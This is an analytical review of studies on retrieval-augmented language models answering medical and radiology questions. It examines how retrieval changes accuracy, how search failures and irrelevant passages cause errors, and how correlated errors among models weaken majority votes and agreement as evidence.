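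Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, used two German guidelines, one on acute stroke and one on narrowed carotid arteries in the neck. A neuroradiologist and a radiologist wrote 85 questions. The same neuroradiologist and a neurologist rated the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong, without knowing which model produced them. GPT-4o-mini answered 17 questions correctly without retrieval (20%) and 49 with it (58%), an odds ratio of about 5.4. Its wrong answers fell from 28 to 13. Three other models answered only with retrieval, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was correct on 71%.

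GPT-4o improved similarly on questions about American neurology guidelines. In *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*, it answered 130 questions four times each. When it could search the documents, its share of correct answers rose from 60% to 87%, and its share of wrong answers fell from 12% to 4%.

Access to a guideline does not always help this much. *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* tested ten models on the use of antibiotics to prevent an infection of the heart's lining. Retrieval brought no significant gain, and accuracy varied widely among the models.

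### Failed searches and failed readings

Vach and colleagues sorted the 50 wrong answers from their four models with retrieval by cause. The search was at fault in 40 of them. Some passages mixed up surgery and stenting, two treatments for a narrowed carotid artery, and some tables became unreadable when the software processed the documents. In eight cases the model misinterpreted adequate text, such as an age limit for an operation that relieves pressure after a stroke, or added claims of its own. The other two errors came from vague questions.

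All four models read the same five passages for each question, so when the search missed information, all four lacked it. Each model made between 8 and 11 errors of this kind. The counts do not show how often the models made these errors on the same questions, but the design makes a large overlap likely.

Vach and colleagues also compared five search methods on 384 questions that a language model had written, each from a single passage. Keyword search found the original passage among its top five results for 82% of the questions, and the four vector methods did so for 34% to 78%. A question written from a passage tends to reuse the passage's words, which favours keyword search, so doctors' own questions might produce a different ranking.

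Vollmer and colleagues gave DeepSeek the right section of the guideline directly. It scored 4.96 out of 5 with no hallucinations, compared with 4.44 when it had to rely on search. So at least one strong model made almost no reading errors on questions with a clear answer in the text.

A source may also lack the answer. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, retrieval from guidelines slightly lowered the scores of Llama 3.1-8B and MedGemma-27B, a model adapted to medicine. The models often responded that the excerpts lacked the necessary information, and sometimes they did not answer the question. One such question was which cells HIV mainly infects, basic biology that a treatment guideline has little reason to explain.

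When the researchers then removed the questions on which the models had reported missing information, retrieval improved Llama's scores on complex questions but still lowered them on simple ones. This analysis shows how good evidence can help, but it overstates the overall benefit of retrieval, because doctors cannot remove in advance the questions that their source fails to cover.

### From the search to the answer, fact by fact

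In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) traced the evidence through each step in much finer detail. They used 100 questions that patients had asked doctors online and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing examination. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without retrieval, giving 800 answers.

Each question had a list of facts that an adequate answer must contain, 1,924 facts in all. Doctors had written the lists for the patients' questions, and GPT-4o extracted the lists for the examination questions from expert explanations. Eighteen medical students, residents and fellows then made 80,482 judgements about whether the facts appeared in the retrieved passages, the cited sources and the answers.

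The search covered tens of millions of texts, including PubMed, Wikipedia, textbooks and clinical guidelines, and returned 16 passages per question. Of these passages, 21.8% contained any of the required facts. For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 did. Together, the passages covered 53.6% of the required facts for patients' questions but 27.8% for examination questions. A likely reason is that an examination question describes a patient's symptoms, while the passage needed to answer it may be about a disease the question doesn't mention.

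GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages that the search had found, and Llama cited about a quarter. More than half of the passages that each model cited were irrelevant. A third of Llama's references matched no retrieved passage. The researchers looked up a sample of these references and could not confirm the existence of 77% of them.

The answers were slightly worse with retrieval. The number free of factual errors fell from 136 of 200 to 124 for GPT-4o and from 79 to 77 for Llama. If the pooled odds ratio of 1.35 had applied to this measure, GPT-4o would have risen from 68% to about 74% instead of falling to 62%. The 12-answer difference is small, and the experts agreed only moderately on what counted as factual, so the results are better evidence that retrieval failed to help than that it did serious harm.

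The losses occurred when the search missed a required fact. In those cases, Llama's coverage of such facts fell from 46.7% without retrieval to 39.4% with it, apparently because the retrieved passages were about something else and the model left out facts it would have mentioned without them. When the search found the fact and the model cited the passage, coverage rose from 51.9% to 57.1%. A doctor would have trouble noticing the omissions, since they leave no visible error in the text.

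Irrelevant passages also introduced errors. GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that used that dose but did not examine its safety. A search on whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama included some of this material in its answer.

### Searching with a first guess

Kim and colleagues then tried to improve both steps. For the search, they had each model first answer the question without retrieval, then used that answer and its reasoning as the search text. The reasoning is more likely than the question to name the relevant disease. They also trained a small model on the experts' judgements to filter out irrelevant passages. If the filter removed every passage, the answering model worked without any.

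They tested the combination on five sets of medical questions (2,374 in total) and on 1,278 difficult cases from the journal *JAMA*. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same model without retrieval.

| Model | Question sets, ordinary retrieval | Question sets, repaired retrieval | *JAMA* cases, ordinary retrieval | *JAMA* cases, repaired retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
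| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.1 | +6.6 | −0.3 | +5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.7 | +2.6 | −0.7 | +3.5 |
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.5 | −2.2 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.6 | −1.0 | −5.0 | −1.0 |

Ordinary retrieval lowered accuracy on the question sets for six of the nine models. The repaired version beat ordinary retrieval for all nine and beat the model alone for all but the two strongest, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. The arithmetic of odds ratios could explain a smaller gain for GPT-5.4, but not a decline. Kim and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already contain most of the information in common medical sources, so retrieved passages add little, and a poor one can still lead to a wrong answer.

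They also used 2,019 real dermatology consultations, which are not public and therefore unlikely to have been in any model's training data. With the repaired retrieval, Llama-3.1-8B's first-listed diagnosis was right 10.5 percentage points more often than without retrieval. But dermatologists who reviewed 40 cases found that the model missed a severe or urgent diagnosis in six of them, with or without retrieval.

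A search based on a model's first guess can also fail when that guess is wrong. In one paediatric case, the model's initial reasoning favoured parvovirus B19, a common childhood virus that often causes a rash. Kim and colleagues used only that reasoning as the search text, without the original question, and this steered the search towards parvovirus. The correct diagnosis was ehrlichiosis, a tick-borne bacterial infection treated with antibiotics. The search returned no evidence for it, so the model had nothing to correct its first guess. Among the 27 cases whose searches the experts checked, the repaired method had no relevant passage in its top eight results for six cases, compared with five for ordinary retrieval.

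If each model in a panel uses this method to search with its own first answer, models with different guesses will read different passages, so they are less likely to pick up the same error from the search than models that share one report, as in RaR. But each search also leans towards the model's first answer. Two models that both began with parvovirus would each find passages about parvovirus, and their agreement would seem better supported than it was. Kim and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the search works.

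### Why averages and audits disagree

The kind of question explains much of the difference. The strength of a recommendation in a German guideline is written in one place, and few models will have memorised it. Examination questions and published cases test general medicine, which appears many times in training data. Kim and colleagues point out that benchmarks like theirs rarely include recent guidelines, a hospital's own protocols or a patient's records, for which the case for retrieval is strongest. Their results for GPT-5.4 therefore do not show that a strong model can do without retrieval when a question depends on such material.

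The effect of retrieval also depends on the strength of the model. In *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*, a test in rheumatology, small models benefited most consistently. Wind and colleagues found neither a significant gain nor a general decline for the largest models in radiology. GPT-5 improved significantly, by 0.64 points, on the 25 additional oral-cancer questions. Strong models seem to improve when the source contains a specific fact they lack, and to get worse when a broad search returns loosely related text.

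Search quality differed greatly between the studies. Vollmer and colleagues' search found the right section of a single guideline 92% of the time, while the 16 passages in Kim and colleagues' audit covered 41% of the required facts. The two measures differ, but not enough to explain the whole gap. Smaller collections did not always give better results, however. When Kim and colleagues searched only medical reference works or only Wikipedia, accuracy on the *JAMA* cases fell below that of the models without search. Only the full mixture of sources improved results for every type of question.

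Most of the pooled studies score the final answer, but a right answer can come with poor evidence. In the *JAMA* cases the experts audited, the repaired retrieval raised Llama's accuracy from 60% to 71%, yet 36% of the passages Llama cited were irrelevant. Kim and colleagues recommend comparing a model with and without retrieval on questions from its intended use, and checking the search and citations as well as the answers. They also recommend repeating the comparison whenever the model, search method or source changes.

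## When agreement between models is evidence of correctness

The comparisons so far score one model at a time. When a doctor gives a case to three models and gets the same diagnosis from each, their agreement is additional evidence for that diagnosis. The strength of this evidence depends on whether the models tend to be wrong about the same cases. Probability theory can quantify this and explain how retrieval could improve every model but still make the group less reliable.

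### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. His theorem assumes that voters choose between two answers, that each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that their errors are independent, so learning that one voter is wrong does not change the chance that another is. Under these conditions a larger (odd-numbered) group is more likely to choose the right answer by majority vote, and a very large one is almost certain to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares such voters to repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth.

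Suppose three models each answer 74% of questions correctly and their errors are independent. All three are right 40.5% of the time (0.74³) and exactly two are right 42.7% of the time (3 × 0.74² × 0.26), so the majority is right 83.2% of the time. If retrieval raises each model's accuracy to 81% and the errors stay independent, the majority is right 90.5% of the time. But if all three follow the retrieved text so closely that they always give the same answer, the majority is right only 81% of the time, about two points less than without retrieval.

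| Three models, two possible answers | Each model right | Majority right | All three agree | Right when all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval, independent | 74% | 83.2% | 42% | 96% |
| With retrieval, independent | 81% | 90.5% | 54% | 99% |
| With retrieval, identical answers | 81% | 81% | 100% | 81% |

The last column matters to a doctor who treats disagreement between models as a warning. Independent models are rarely wrong when they all agree, and their disagreements show the doctor which cases to check again. Identical models never disagree, so the doctor gets no warning about the 19 answers in 100 that they get wrong.

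The more possible answers a question has, the less likely independent models are to choose the same wrong one by chance. If three independent models are each 74% accurate on four-option questions, and their errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, their unanimous answers are right 99.5% of the time. Agreement is evidence of correctness to the extent that models agree more often when they are right than when they are wrong.

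When two models give the same answer, the chance that it is right is r / (r + wc), where r is the share of questions both get right, w is the share both get wrong, and c is how often they pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two independent models with 80% accuracy on four-option questions have r = 64%, w = 4% and c = 1/3, so 98% of their shared answers are right. If both models stay at 80% accuracy but fail together more often, with r = 70%, w = 10% and c = 60%, only 92% of their shared answers are right. A doctor who trusts a shared answer would then be wrong about 8% of the time instead of 2%, although neither model is less accurate.

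### How many independent opinions a panel contains

Error correlation, ρ, is the usual measure of how strongly two models tend to fail on the same questions. Each model's results are recorded as a list, with a 1 for every question it gets wrong and a 0 for every question it gets right, and ρ is the correlation between the two lists. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models get exactly the same questions wrong. If each model has error rate e and both are wrong on a share b of the questions, ρ = (b − e²) / (e(1 − e)).

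In the example near the start of this report, two models were each wrong on 20 of 100 questions without retrieval, and both were wrong on 8. That gives ρ = (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.25. With retrieval, each was wrong on 10, but both were still wrong on 8, so ρ rises to 0.78.

The value of ρ determines how many independent models a panel is equivalent to. The share of the panel that is right varies from question to question, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives its variance for N equally accurate models as p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where p is each model's accuracy. For independent models, the last factor is 1. A correlated panel therefore has the same variance as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent models, which is the panel's effective number. For the two models in the example, the effective number falls from 1.6 to 1.1. Adding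 models helps less and less, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average ρ was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent models. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, whereas independent models with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. On two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

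All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs, and 90.9% of those unanimous answers were right. If the models' errors had been independent, practically all of them would have been right. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, and they gave the same wrong answer on 29 of those, although each pair had two possible wrong answers. Some of these "errors" may be defensible readings, because the reference answer was the majority view of 100 people and Kohli deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed. But adjusting for how much people disagreed about each pair accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall.

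Ten copies of the same model provide even less evidence. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found ρ = 0.70 among copies of Llama 3.1 8B that answered questions built around popular misconceptions. By the formula, ten such copies provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models, and forty provide hardly more. Between model families, ρ was 0.40. Training on human preferences, which teaches a model to favour answers people rate highly, raised ρ from 0.56 to 0.80 for one open model.

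These figures change the three-model example, which assumed that the models were independent before retrieval. Real panels are not. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from three models, uses a model of voting in which some questions are harder for every voter. On its assumptions, the majority of three is right with probability p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − ρ)²/(1 + ρ), which falls from Condorcet's value at ρ = 0 to p at ρ = 1. With 74% accuracy and ρ = 0.4, the majority before retrieval is right only 76.4% of the time, not 83.2%. Retrieval that raises each model's accuracy to 81% then improves the panel even if it makes the answers identical. In that case, the panel would get worse only if ρ was below about 0.09 before retrieval.

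If the models gave identical answers, the majority vote would be 81% accurate, the same as each model, whereas it would have reached 83.5% if ρ had stayed at 0.4. Disagreement would also no longer reveal any of the panel's errors. But the vote could get worse while every model improved only if the models started out far more independent than those in any panel in these studies. None of the studies used medical questions, so the starting correlation in medicine could differ.

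### One report as a common cause

Models can make the same errors even when they never see one another's answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to infer that voters err independently because they don't influence one another. Witnesses who mislead one juror tend to mislead the others, and a shared language or method tends to have the same effect. For language models, the shared causes of error include overlapping training text and the wording of the question. Retrieval adds another, the retrieved passage, which is the same for every model in designs like RaR.

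Dietrich and List (2002) adapted Condorcet's jury theorem in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. In the classical theorem, each juror has, in effect, a private clue about the truth. In their version, the truth produces one body of evidence that all the jurors judge from. The jurors can still disagree, because they may read the evidence differently or overlook part of it, but their errors are independent only once the evidence is fixed. In one example, wind blows an innocent person's hair onto the scene of a crime, and even an ideal reader of that evidence would convict. Dietrich and List proved that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence does not mislead.

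As a made-up example, suppose 5% of retrieved reports are misleading. Models are right 85% of the time when the report is sound and 20% when it is misleading, and their errors are otherwise independent. Average accuracy is 0.95 × 85% + 0.05 × 20% = 81.75%. For questions with two possible answers, the table compares panels of models that share a report with panels of equally accurate models whose errors are fully independent.

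| Models in panel | Majority right, shared report | Majority right, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.75% | 81.75% |
| 3 | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| 9 | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| Very many | 95% | 100% |

When the report misleads, four in five models are wrong, so the majority of a very large panel is always wrong and the panel's accuracy cannot exceed 95%. Adding answer options would not help. Even if the wrong 80% were spread over three wrong options, at least one of them would get more than 25% of the votes, while the right option would get 20%.

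Voting improves accuracy, as the middle column shows, and a panel of three models that share a report does almost as well as an independent panel. But sharing a report makes unanimous agreement weaker evidence that the answer is correct. When nine models share a report and all agree, they are right 97% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would be right so close to 100% of the time that a doctor could ignore the difference. Nearly all the unanimous mistakes come from the 5% of reports that are misleading, which are the cases where the doctor most needs a dissenting answer.

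The error correlation in this example is only 0.13, compared with 0.39 in Kohli's panel, but it is an average over all questions. On a small group of questions, checking the models against one another fails almost completely.

A figure of 5% may be realistic. In the stroke and carotid test by Vach and colleagues, failed searches caused 8 to 11 wrong answers on 85 questions for each of the four models, so even a tenth is possible with an ordinary search. However, a missing passage differs from a misleading one, because a model that detects that the passage is missing can answer from its training.

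Unlike Dietrich and List's jurors, who know nothing about the case beyond the shared evidence, language models also have knowledge from training. A model that remembers the right diagnosis may reject a bad passage. If models were right more than half the time despite misleading reports, a large panel would outvote the errors and the 95% ceiling would disappear. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on the 20% figure, which only experiments can supply. The models' memories are not independent of one another either, which limits how far they can make up for a bad report.

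The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tension between Condorcet's assumptions that voters err independently and that they are more often right than wrong. Errors are independent only when all their common causes, including the evidence, are taken as given. But in some cases the evidence is misleading, and voters given that evidence are no longer more often right than wrong. The two assumptions therefore seldom hold together, whatever the choice of panel. A later version of the theorem assumes only that voters are competent more often than not across different bodies of evidence. Under this version, larger groups still do better but never become infallible.

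### Models share errors without retrieval

To attribute shared errors to retrieval, we need to know how many errors the models shared before it was added. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied shared errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions in 1,800 pairs. For each pair of models on the leaderboards, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong.

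On the second leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, two models that both answered wrongly chose the same option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the first, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Every pair on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second exceeded the random rate. Wrong answers matched more often between models from the same company or with the same architecture. They also matched more often between more accurate models, even after allowing for company and architecture. In one case, models from Google and the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, though Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

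Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and two models that share nothing could choose the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and that some questions are harder than others. Why two models make the same error matters little to a hospital that relies on the second model as a check. It matters a good deal for judging retrieval, where the 33% expected from random choice is the wrong baseline.

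Models also tend to make the same errors on specialist material. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

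Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, estimated how much error would remain in a majority vote even with an unlimited number of models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that accepted or rejected items in four tasks, such as checking facts and reviewing code. Instead of ρ, they used a related correlation between the hidden scores they assume lie behind each yes-or-no vote. It averaged about 0.6 between open models from different families. If a single model is 80% accurate, the range of correlations they measured implies that an infinitely large majority vote would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors, or 4 to 18 wrong answers in 100. The calculation assumes that all members are equally accurate and equally correlated. After adjusting for capability and task, pairs from the same family were not clearly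 more alike than other pairs, so buying models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than it seems to.

Errors were more strongly correlated in a forecasting study, though this result needs more careful interpretation. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the prediction site Metaculus. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro estimates that three such models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the standard formula gives 1.2.

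Part of that 0.77 correlation arises because each model's error is its forecast minus the same outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. A high correlation can therefore reflect hard-to-predict questions as well as shared mistakes. All three models did share a bias, overestimating how often the answer would be yes. Crowd forecasts on Metaculus were clearly more accurate than any of the models'.

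The models in these studies are older than those a hospital would install now, so the figures may not carry over. But the association with accuracy suggests that the figures would not fall as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which uses a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy, also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

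### The monoculture argument

Kleinberg and Raghavan model a related problem in hiring markets. Two firms, in random order, each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is somewhat more accurate than the human evaluators, but it gives both firms the same ranking. If both firms use it, the second must hire the second-ranked candidate, whereas its own evaluator would assess the remaining candidates independently.

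The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must on average be better than its own second choice. Second, a firm that hires second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Under these conditions, there is always some level of accuracy above the human's at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, even though both would hire better people if both used humans. This is not true of every level above the human's, since an algorithm that ranked almost perfectly would leave both firms better off.

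In the three-model example, every member also improves while the group gets worse, but the cause is different. The panel loses accuracy because its members no longer correct one another, not because they compete for the same candidates.

Kim, Garg and colleagues also tested the hiring argument in simulated markets where language models ranked real résumés. Firms hired worst when they all used the same model, as the theory predicts. They hired best when they used the latest models from five companies, which were more accurate than randomly picked models but also more correlated, so accuracy mattered more than variety here. Applicants who found jobs got employers they ranked higher when every firm used the same model. But using models from different suppliers did little for applicants who were rejected everywhere. When 20 firms each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants still got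 no interview. If each firm had independently chosen a quarter of the applicants to interview, fewer than 1% would have got none.

Research on outcome homogenisation studies the people whom every system fails. Bommasani measures it as the rate at which all systems fail the same person, divided by the rate expected if their failures were independent, so a value of 1 means no more than chance. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems that recognise speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text, with three systems for each task and 11 datasets in all. On every dataset, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken commands, their error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If those errors were independent, all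 three systems would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed together on 12.9%, almost five times as many.

Toups and colleagues also followed the systems from 2020 to 2022, which is relevant here because retrieval is another way to improve a model. When one system improved, only 10% of the cases it newly got right were ones the other two both got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have fixed. Most of the improvement therefore went to people whom another system already served correctly. None of these systems used retrieved text, and a good passage might fix more of the shared errors because it can supply a fact that every model lacks.

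Toups and colleagues compared prominent AI models with board-certified dermatologists on photographs of skin disease. The dermatologists' outcomes were more alike than the models', so agreement beyond chance is not unique to AI models. But the models' outcomes were more alike on darker skin than on lighter skin, while the dermatologists' showed no such difference. Measuring each model's error rate separately would not reveal this pattern. When one model misdiagnoses a patient, a second model may help less if the patient has darker skin.

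A ratio like Bommasani's can mislead without the counts behind it. In the example with two models, both are wrong on 8 of 100 questions with or without retrieval. The ratio still rises from 2 to 8, because retrieval removed errors that the models did not share and so lowered the number of joint errors expected by chance from 4 to 1.

### Counting shared wrong answers

One can test whether retrieval makes models share errors by computing Kim, Garg and colleagues' measure for the same models and questions with and without retrieval. The run without retrieval is a fairer baseline than random choice because it already includes the effects of tempting answer options and overlap in the models' training.

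The rate at which two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong should be reported with the raw counts, because retrieval changes which questions the models get wrong. Suppose that without retrieval, two models are both wrong on 20 of 100 questions and give the same wrong answer on 8 of them, a rate of 40%. With retrieval, they are both wrong on 10 and give the same wrong answer on 6. The rate has risen to 60%, but the doctor sees a shared wrong answer 6 times instead of 8. Retrieval may have corrected the errors on which the models differed and left the hard questions that have one very tempting wrong answer.

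If the models gave the same wrong answers to all 6 of those questions without retrieval, retrieval did no harm there. If 4 of them are questions that at least one model got right without retrieval, the retrieved text has probably removed disagreement that used to expose the errors, and someone should read the passages for those 4. A second run without retrieval would show how many answers change by chance alone. A clinician should also check the answer key, which was in doubt in the scoliosis case.

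## Thirty-four models given the same radiology evidence

Farajiamiri and colleagues compared the answers that 34 models gave to the same radiology questions with and without retrieved evidence. They posted a preprint in March 2026 and published a revised version in the journal *Patterns* in August. The main results are the same in both, but the revision adds a comparison of 15 models, corrects several counts and describes the study's limits more fully.

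### The panel and its reports

The 34 models range from Qwen2.5-0.5B, with half a billion parameters, to Kimi-K2.5, with a trillion, and include Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They answered the 104 case questions and 65 board-style questions that Wind and colleagues had used to test RaR, once without retrieval and once with a RaR report on each question, which was the same for every model. This gave 5,746 answers in each condition.

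Each model answered only once per condition, so the study cannot show how many answers would have changed on an identical second run. Farajiamiri and colleagues used the least random settings available, but users can't adjust the randomness of some models, such as OpenAI's o3.

Twenty-five of the 34 models are the ones that Wind and colleagues had tested, and their combined scores match the earlier ones. The study therefore mostly re-examines existing answers, now as a group's answers, and is not an independent replication. Counting adapted versions, 22 of the models also come from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OpenAI's models). Models from the same family may make the same mistakes, so the journal version treats its group measures as descriptions of this panel only.

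### Measuring agreement and correctness

For each question, let n(o) be the number of models that choose option o, let N be the number of models (34), and let p(o) = n(o)/N. Farajiamiri and colleagues compute three numbers:

- Majority share: M = (largest n(o)) / N
- Share correct: R = n(correct option) / N
- Answer entropy: H = −Σ p(o) ln p(o), summed over the options that at least one model chose

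Entropy is 0 when all the models agree and reaches ln 4, or 1.39, when they divide equally among four options. If 33 models choose one option and one chooses another, entropy is −(33/34) ln(33/34) − (1/34) ln(1/34) = 0.029 + 0.104 = 0.13. A split of 29, 4 and 1 gives 0.49.

Entropy ignores which option is right. It is also 0.13 when 33 models choose the wrong diagnosis and one chooses the right one.

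### More right answers, fewer split panels

| Measure | Without reports | With reports |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 4,269 (74%) | 4,664 (81%) |
| Wrong answers | 1,477 | 1,082 |
| Mean R | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Median R | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Median M | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Median H | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Questions with R of 0.8 or more | 50% | 72% |
| Questions with R from 0.4 up to 0.8 | 41% | 17% |
| Questions with R below 0.4 | 9% | 11% |

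The median number of models that agreed on an answer rose from 29 of 34 without a report to 33 with one, and the median number that answered correctly rose from 27 to 32. The median entropy with reports was 0.13, which corresponds to one model disagreeing with the other 33.

Mean R equals the panel's average accuracy, since both are the number of right answers divided by the number of answers. Its rise from 0.74 to 0.81 therefore repeats the finding that models improve with retrieval. The bands at the bottom of the table show what else changed. Questions that split the panel became much rarer, and most of them moved into the top band. But the number of questions that most models failed rose from about 15 to about 19, although the panel made 395 fewer errors overall.

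Entropy fell on 115 questions, rose on 31 and stayed the same on 23. Mean entropy must have fallen from 0.50 to 0.31, not to 0.40 as both versions of the study state, so agreement between the models rose more than the published figure implies. Mean entropy with reports was 0.38 on the 104 case questions and 0.20 on the 65 board questions, which averages to 0.31 over all 169. The mean change of −0.19 gives the same result.

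The P value for the fall in entropy, 5.6 × 10⁻⁹, is identical to the one for the rise in R. This looks like a copying error, because the case questions alone give an entropy P value almost as small (9.4 × 10⁻⁹) and the board questions also show a fall. The counts of 115 and 31 still make the direction of the change clear.

### Two ways of counting a right answer

Part of the rise in R may come from the scoring. When the most popular answer is right, M and R count the same models, so they must be equal. Without reports, the majority was right on 153 questions, with an average M of 0.85. That amounts to about 4,420 votes for the right option (153 × 0.85 × 34), yet the study counts only 4,269 right answers from the models on all 169 questions. Rounding cannot explain the difference. With reports, the same calculation gives about 4,610 votes, which is consistent with the total of 4,664 right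 answers.

The scoring rules in the March preprint may explain this. A response that mentioned several options counted as right only if it unambiguously selected the correct one. Otherwise, software recorded the last option it named as the model's vote. A response that hedged but named the right option last could therefore count as wrong in R and as a vote for the right answer in M.

The preprint's supplement lists the first ten questions of each set, and several show the effect. On the first board question, all 34 models voted for the right answer without a report, but only 31 count toward R. On case question 6, 20 models voted for the right answer with a report, but only 11 count toward R, so the question falls in the lowest band even though most models got it right.

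The models without reports were therefore probably more than 74% accurate, and the reports probably improved accuracy by less than seven percentage points. The published totals do not allow an exact correction.

### Which models gained

| Model | Right without reports (of 169) | Right with reports | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 138 | 154 | +16 |
| GPT-5.2 | 134 | 147 | +13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 144 | 148 | +4 |
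| Qwen3-235B | 146 | 144 | −2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 148 | 142 | −6 |
| Ministral-8B | 91 | 128 | +37 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 63 | 81 | +18 |

Thirty models scored higher with the reports, one scored the same and three scored lower. The gain was statistically significant for 11 models, seven of which have 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the twelfth-best score without reports and the best score with them. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score of the 34 models without reports but gave six fewer correct answers with them. That loss could easily be due to chance (P = 0.34), as could the smaller losses of Palmyra-X5 and Qwen3-235B, which had tied for second place without reports. The top scorers in any single run owe some of their lead to luck, so a few of them would be expected to score lower in the next. A summary by GPT-4o-mini may also add little to what models this strong already know.

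For a hospital that may have to change models, the spread of scores matters more than any one model's gain. Excluding Qwen2.5-0.5B, which is too weak for the job with or without reports, the models gave 86 to 148 correct answers without reports and 121 to 154 with them. Switching from the best model to the worst would have meant 62 fewer correct answers without reports and 33 fewer with them.

On the 104 case questions, the nine models new to the panel gave 759 right answers out of 936 without reports (81%) and 771 with them (82%), while the 25 older models rose from 67% to 75%. On the board questions, the new models rose from 76% to 89% with reports. Without reports, the older models scored much higher on the board questions than on the cases, while the new models scored lower.

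Eight of the nine new models came out between December 2025 and February 2026, so their training data are more likely to include the case questions, in which case the reports would help them little. The strict scoring of hedged answers may also have lowered their scores on the board questions. If training overlap is the main reason, the board set better estimates how much the reports help recent models.

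### The majority vote did not improve

Accuracy rose for 30 of the 34 models when they were given reports, but their most popular answer was right slightly less often, on 149 questions instead of 153. Without reports, this majority vote got five more questions right than the best single model. With reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and o3 each got more questions right than the vote.

A loss of four questions is weak evidence that voting became worse. Even if exactly four questions had changed, all from right to wrong, the two-sided P value would be 0.125. There is better support for the claim that voting stopped adding much. It raised accuracy from a panel average of 74% to 91% without reports, but only from 81% to 88% with them.

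These counts are also flawed because Farajiamiri and colleagues calculated M, the majority share, from options A to D only. They did this so that the four-option case questions and five-option board questions would have the same options, but the right answer to three board questions was E. Board question 9 appears to be one of them. With the report, the number of models credited with the right answer to that question rose from 19 to 31, but the preprint records a wrong majority both times and a fall in agreement, with M dropping from 0.12 to 0.06. With 34 models and five options, at least one option must get seven votes, so M cannot be lower than 0.21. The true M with the report was about 0.91.

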